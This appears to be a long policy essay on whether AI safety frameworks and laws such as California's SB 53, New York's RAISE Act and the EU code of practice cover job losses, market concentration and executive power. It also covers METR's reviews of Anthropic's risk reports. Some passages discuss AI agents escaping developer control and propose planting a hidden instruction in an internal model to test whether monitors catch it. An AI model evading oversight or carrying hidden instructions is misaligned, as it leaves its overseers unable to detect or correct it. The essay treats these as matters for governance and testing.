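In February, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published its original review together with an updated one, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. An outsider with access to private information could therefore tell the company that its argument was inadequate, and say so in public.

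The August reviews were more favourable but harder for readers to check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. It also said that the models might already have crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic had estimated that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Zinner notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private report.

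METR based these judgements partly on a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. A detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be dangerous in careless hands, but it would also be valuable to competitors, so Anthropic had both safety and commercial reasons to remove the same material.

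Anthropic had the right to veto publication of another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. They expected later reviews to have different terms. Even an unused veto makes the published reviews less informative, because readers can't know whether a harsher one went unpublished. In the later reviews, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, which is a partial remedy.

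Anthropic's own reports have been fairly candid. In August, the company disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It also downgraded one of its verdicts from February. A company determined to look good would have left this out. But the February verdict, which the company's executives approved, was wrong while the filters were off. Honest people can miss a problem in their own work for months, and deliberate concealment by an executive would be harder to detect than a forgotten filter.

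### What an independent assessment would need

None of these reviews examined Anthropic's power. METR looked at automated research and misaligned models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the danger that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. The study shows that four competitors will let the same outsider examine their internal use of AI. A similar study could examine what the companies' executives can do with those agents.

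The reviewers would need different access. Amodei has proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and reports that Anthropic has begun to do this. That access is enough to see how a team trains a model, but it may not be enough to see what the chief executive has asked a few trusted engineers to do. To check that, reviewers would need records of who can change models and logs, including the most senior people's permissions, and the terms on which the company gives restricted models to others.

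Reviewers would also need to be independent of the people they were checking. Anthropic's criteria for reviewers are a good start. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to hire them. For an assessment of the company's leaders, the trust or a public body should choose and pay the reviewers, and the chief executive should have no power to edit or end the review. Reviewers who found something alarming would need to be able to report it directly to people who could remove an executive.

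Part of such an assessment could resemble an ordinary safety test. With the board's permission, a reviewer could ask a senior engineer to hide a harmless instruction in an internal model, such as recommending a particular brand of tea, without warning the staff who monitor training. If nobody noticed within a month, the company would know that its controls could also miss a harmful instruction. A framework could set a pass mark for this test and require a company that fell short to improve its controls before giving its models more of the research to do.

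Market dominance would be much harder for such reviewers to assess. They would need to compare sales, contracts and computing power across all the large developers, including any that refused to cooperate, and a private organisation has no power to demand those records.

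## Whether governments cover what the frameworks leave out

Governments can demand those records. They can also tax, pay benefits and break up companies, which is why defenders of narrow frameworks would leave job losses and market power to them. That defence is much weaker if governments are not dealing with these problems.

The new American laws on frontier AI cover almost none of what the frameworks leave out. The EU's rules come closer, but largely let developers choose what to cover. Older laws on employment and competition do more, though few apply before a model is released.

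### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to follow it. In the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions:

- **Scale:** the model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
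- **Single incident:** the harm arises from one event.
- **Conduct:** in that event, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

Suppose a model replaces 25,000 accountants who each earn $50,000. They lose $1.25 billion in wages in the first year, which is enough to meet the dollar threshold. But an American employee whom the employer can dismiss at any time generally has no property right in next year's wages. Even if a court counted those wages as property, the losses would come from thousands of separate decisions by employers. The model also would not have done anything on the list of conduct. Unemployment could reach 30% without meeting the conduct condition, as long as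 the models only did the work their users gave them.

Harm from market power comes slightly closer to meeting the conditions. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held, in Reiter v. Sonotone, that consumers who pay too much because of an antitrust violation suffer an injury to their property. That case concerned a different statute, but it suggests that $1 billion in overcharges could count as a loss of property. They would still fail the other two conditions, because they would build up over many sales and the model would not have carried out any of the listed acts.

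The law also excludes any fall in the value of shares. If a new model reduced the value of rival software companies by $100 billion, none of that loss would count. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators added this exemption by amendment. The exemption is sensible, because without it any product good enough to ruin its competitors might count as a catastrophe. It also shows that legislators considered at least one kind of economic harm from AI and chose to leave it out.

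The definition was evidently written with disobedient models and outside attackers in mind, and it fits a takeover by a developer's own executives badly. If a chief executive directed a model to break into government computers, the attack would have human oversight, and the model would be obeying its developer rather than evading control. The definition would cover the plot only if it involved a listed weapon or if the model carried out the attack unsupervised.

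Other parts of SB 53 do more about insiders. A developer's framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes by insiders, and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Large developers must also give staff who work on serious safety incidents an anonymous way to report dangers. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter, but the company need not show a report to an officer or director accused in it. That exception partly fills a gap in Anthropic's policy, which has no special rule for complaints about the chief executive. The rule on model weights covers only unauthorised changes, though, and a chief executive may have the authority to approve a change.

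New York's RAISE Act now uses almost the same definition. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment added the single-incident requirement (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The original definition would also have excluded job losses, because it required the same general kinds of model conduct.

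The New York law, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains one small measure on corporate power. A large developer must tell the state who owns 5% or more of it if it is privately held, but the threshold is 50% if it is publicly traded. If Anthropic goes ahead with its plan to sell shares to the public, it may therefore no longer have to name any owners.

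### Whether these laws could grow

Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine which companies the law covers. Its mandate does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", which sets the harms those companies must assess. Legislators can still change that definition, but not as part of this regular review.

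New York's law leaves more room for expansion. From 2028, the office that administers the RAISE Act must publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the law. It can also consider new reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office might try to use that power to ask developers for employment data, but a developer could reply that the law's stated purpose is to address catastrophic risks. It would be much safer for the legislature to clearly instruct the office to collect that data.

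California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, and New York can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. These fines strengthen existing promises but also give company lawyers a reason to keep new ones out. A promise about jobs would probably fall outside the legal definition of a framework, which covers only catastrophic risks. Still, a cautious lawyer would put it in a separate economic policy paper, where breaking it could not lead to an argument about fines.

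SB 53 does address the concentration of computing power, by setting up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and smaller companies access to the machines that advanced AI requires. Three of the group's 14 members are to represent workers' organisations. The provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it. Even so, it shows that a government can respond to market power in the same law as catastrophic risk without asking developers to test for market power.

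### What the EU asks developers to look for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. Signing it is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes. Earlier drafts divided the risks differently:

| | Second draft | Final code |
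|---|---|---|
| Risks every signatory must assess | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
| Economic harm | "Economic stability", among other risks to consider | "Economic security", among examples to draw on |
| Concentrated power | Only as reliance on a few models, which could all fail at once | "Concentration of power", among examples to draw on |

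The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names job losses and concentrated power, which American law leaves out, but it does not require developers to set a threshold for either. Each signatory lists possible risks, drawing on the Code's examples, and then decides which of them are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the companies and people that use the models.

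Job losses plausibly qualify. A model that could replace half an accounting department would have a large effect on the market, and thousands of businesses could adopt it. The link to advanced capabilities is harder to establish. Freelance translators were already losing work to much weaker models in 2025, so a developer could argue that the risk is not specific to its latest model. A reasonable answer is that cheap translation and the replacement of whole departments are different risks, and that only the newest models make the replacement of whole departments likely.

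Concentrated power fits the category of systemic risk better than job losses do. If one company has a model far ahead of everyone else's, its power comes from having the most advanced capabilities. The code also lists the potential for a small number of people to cause disproportionate harm as a reason to treat a risk as systemic.

Slow harms meet the code's criteria more easily than OpenAI's. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Under the code, speed and irreversibility strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, but neither is required. A risk also does not have to be measurable, and the code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists do not yet have the data to assess fully.

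The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also considered whether the company that makes a model could meaningfully assess a given risk, and noted that in select cases the company might be able to assess a risk but not reduce it. Job losses fit that description fairly well. The final code dropped this consideration. Once a developer identifies a systemic risk, it has to analyse the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and add safeguards if it is not. A developer that might have been willing to publish a forecast of job losses therefore has a strong reason not to call them a systemic risk.

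The public evidence so far suggests that the extra search has changed little. OpenAI's framework for complying with the code covers only the four compulsory risks. It is a public summary, so the company may have considered economic security privately and rejected it, but outsiders cannot see its reasons. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example of how a company might follow the code, includes economic security among the risks to review. Companies could easily copy that sentence, so a regulator would learn more by asking each signatory to explain why it decided that economic security and concentrated power were not systemic risks.

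### Other laws as a reason for leaving risks out

The EU has already had a similar argument about discrimination. The third draft of the code moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one, partly because the drafters thought other laws dealt with such risks better. They cited EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, identifies gaps in each of those laws. The rules on online platforms require risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and only to particular services, such as search engines and app stores. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply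 to finished AI products rather than to the models inside them.

CDT was writing about discrimination and privacy, but its method also works for jobs and markets. Anyone who says that another law covers a risk should be able to name the law, the company it binds and what that company has to do. For example, the Digital Markets Act, which seems the natural law for dealing with a dominant AI developer, may not cover one. CDT pointed out that only some makers of general-purpose models were gatekeepers, and that experts had not agreed on whether the Act in its current form applied to such models.

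CDT also complained that the third draft did not require outside assessors to look beyond the risks the developer had identified. If a developer left out concentrated power, the assessor would not have to ask why.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's list and came back

Law did widen OpenAI's list in one case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous AI. It defined four levels:

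| Level | What the model can produce |
|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Content as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with an ordinary person |
| High | Content as persuasive as someone capable of changing a whole country |
| Critical | Content that can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests |

OpenAI was not allowed to release a model that remained at the High level after safeguards. Its reasoning was partly that persuading people normally takes a lot of human effort, while a model could produce persuasive content up to its own skill level at almost no cost. OpenAI compared a Medium model's effect on politics and marketing to "hiring a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". This means the company once had a threshold for a diffuse social harm, based on how well and how cheaply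 AI could do a human job. A threshold for job losses among accountants would need much the same measures of skill and cost.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category, arguing that much of the problem needed a wider response from society. It pointed to its work on an industry standard for recording where digital content comes from and its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California. It also continued to investigate influence campaigns. Developers could now give the same defence for leaving out jobs.

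Three months later, the EU's code made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks. In May 2026 manipulation reappeared in the framework OpenAI wrote to meet regulators' legal requirements, with a description that borrows some of the code's wording. The EU's code is almost certainly the reason, since California's law does not mention manipulation.

The manipulation category that OpenAI brought back is much weaker than the one it dropped. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has set no levels for manipulation, whereas it has set three for each of the other three risks. It estimates how severe and how likely the harm could be for those three risks, but not yet for manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework did not restore the old category.

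Law can therefore put a subject on a developer's list fairly quickly, but it cannot make the developer good at assessing it. Even a weak start is useful, because a regulator can now ask OpenAI what progress it has made. OpenAI can also do something about a problem that needs social solutions. It can look for networks of accounts that spread propaganda, and it could similarly survey business customers about hiring after it releases a model.

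Economic harm would be harder to add. A legal duty to monitor job losses would probably work, but a duty to reduce the risk to an acceptable level would be hard to apply because job losses come from ordinary use of AI.

### What employment law covers

Governments have accepted that labour effects belong in a discussion of AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries and international organisations support, has a section on them under systemic risks. The 2025 edition also had a section on market concentration, which the 2026 edition no longer covers separately. But the report only summarises evidence, and no company or ministry has to act on it.

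The main American law on mass layoffs, the WARN Act of 1988, generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice before a large layoff at a single site. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers on its notice form whether automation contributed to the layoffs. Their answers could be useful evidence, though an employer can easily attribute the cuts to a reorganisation instead.

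Layoff notices would also miss most of the effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records, because employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing staff. A firm that cuts its yearly intake of trainee accountants from 200 to zero does not have to notify anyone.

A Senate bill introduced in November 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would deal with part of this problem. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had dismissed, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had decided not to fill. Employers would still have to judge what AI had caused, but the figures would at least cover hiring. The bill would place no duty on the developers that sold employers the models.

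Income support has a similar gap. Unemployment insurance in the United States depends on earlier earnings, so a graduate who never gets a first job usually cannot claim it. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to imports, would be an obvious model for helping people displaced by AI, but Congress let it lapse in 2022. The EU's fund for displaced workers has covered large redundancies caused by automation since 2021, but it normally requires at least 200 dismissals, so it too is designed for factory closures rather than for trainees whom nobody hires.

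Governments have the authority and the money to help displaced workers, as the competence argument requires. But existing programmes are a poor match for AI's effects on work, judging by the early evidence, and none of these measures would give a labour ministry warning before a powerful model was released.

### What competition law covers

Market concentration is the effect that governments are best equipped to handle, and courts and competition authorities have already used their powers in AI.

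In September 2025 an American judge, Amit Mehta, barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its products, including the Gemini AI app, after finding that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The case shows that a court can act before a company dominates AI, to stop an old monopoly from creating a new one. But this can be slow. The government had sued Google in 2020, and by the time a similar case against an AI developer ended, the models at issue would be several generations old.

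In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was using its control of WhatsApp to shut out rival AI services. Here too, the Commission was looking at how an established company used the power it already had.

Competition law is less useful against a developer that has the best model. American law forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by improper means, but allows it to win one with a better product. EU law likewise punishes the abuse of a dominant position rather than dominance itself. If businesses all chose one developer's model because it was much better, that developer could become very powerful without breaking either law.

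Investment partnerships can also escape merger control. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that it could not further investigate Amazon's or Google's investments in Anthropic as mergers. It found that Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic, and that Anthropic's British business was too small for the Amazon deal to qualify. In a January 2025 study, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that such partnerships could make it harder for AI developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies access to sensitive information, but the study did not change the terms of any deal.

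These gaps are real, but a developer's framework would be a poor way to fill them. Lawmakers could lower the threshold for reviewing partnerships or extend the Digital Markets Act to AI models, and an authority would then apply the same rule to every company. The defence that market concentration is a problem for governments is therefore mostly right.

### When the danger is the state

The defence works much less well for political power, because governments are among the organisations that might abuse it. Two American state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both exclude risks from lawful activity by the federal government. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. These exemptions are understandable, since a state can hardly regulate the US Army, but they leave the most powerful potential user of AI outside these laws. The EU's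 AI Act similarly does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

According to an October 2026 report in The Next Web, Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

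According to a November account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, however, a court in California had concluded that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

People who distrust governments can reasonably see this as a warning. If a developer's refusal is one of the few obstacles to mass surveillance, a government that can punish the refusal can remove that obstacle. A president who wanted obedient AI systems would have a strong reason to penalise a company for setting conditions on their use.

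But the government's position also has some merit. Nobody elected Anthropic to decide which military operations are acceptable, and if a supplier can change the software an army depends on, its executives could gain power over what that army can do. Critics who want frameworks to cover private power raise the same concern. A better arrangement would have Congress set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, courts enforce them, and outsiders check both the model and how the military uses it. Until then, a developer that leaves the risk of concentrated political power entirely to the government is relying on an institution that may itself be part of that risk.

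The dispute means that developers should keep their own limits on helping with unlawful seizures of power, whatever the law requires. It doesn't justify leaving unemployment insurance or antitrust enforcement to AI companies, because a government that misuses surveillance can still pay benefits competently.

### Who shapes the rules

Developers also influence the laws they want to rely on. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

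Anthropic's own proposals have also met with suspicion. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

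In November, Amodei set out a stronger plan in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to control.

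None of these main measures deals with employment or market concentration. The evaluators might notice executives misusing a model, and the waiting period might slow the arrival of AI that replaces workers, but these would be side effects. In its June framework, Anthropic mostly wants the state to respond to job losses by collecting information and paying for support. That is much milder than the power to stop a developer, which Amodei wants the state to have for catastrophic risks.

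Legislators seem to have started with a narrow idea of catastrophe rather than been persuaded to drop a wider one, so this lobbying does not prove that developers kept jobs out of the safety laws. The definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act resemble those in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. That bill, which OpenAI and several other technology companies opposed, was also about weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by AI.

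But a developer that spends heavily on shaping the law cannot treat what the law leaves out as an independent judgement. Its deference to government would be more believable if it published the bills it drafts and its positions on measures such as the Hawley–Warner bill. A company that says job losses are the government's responsibility, and then lobbies against having to report them, gives outsiders good reason to doubt its explanation.
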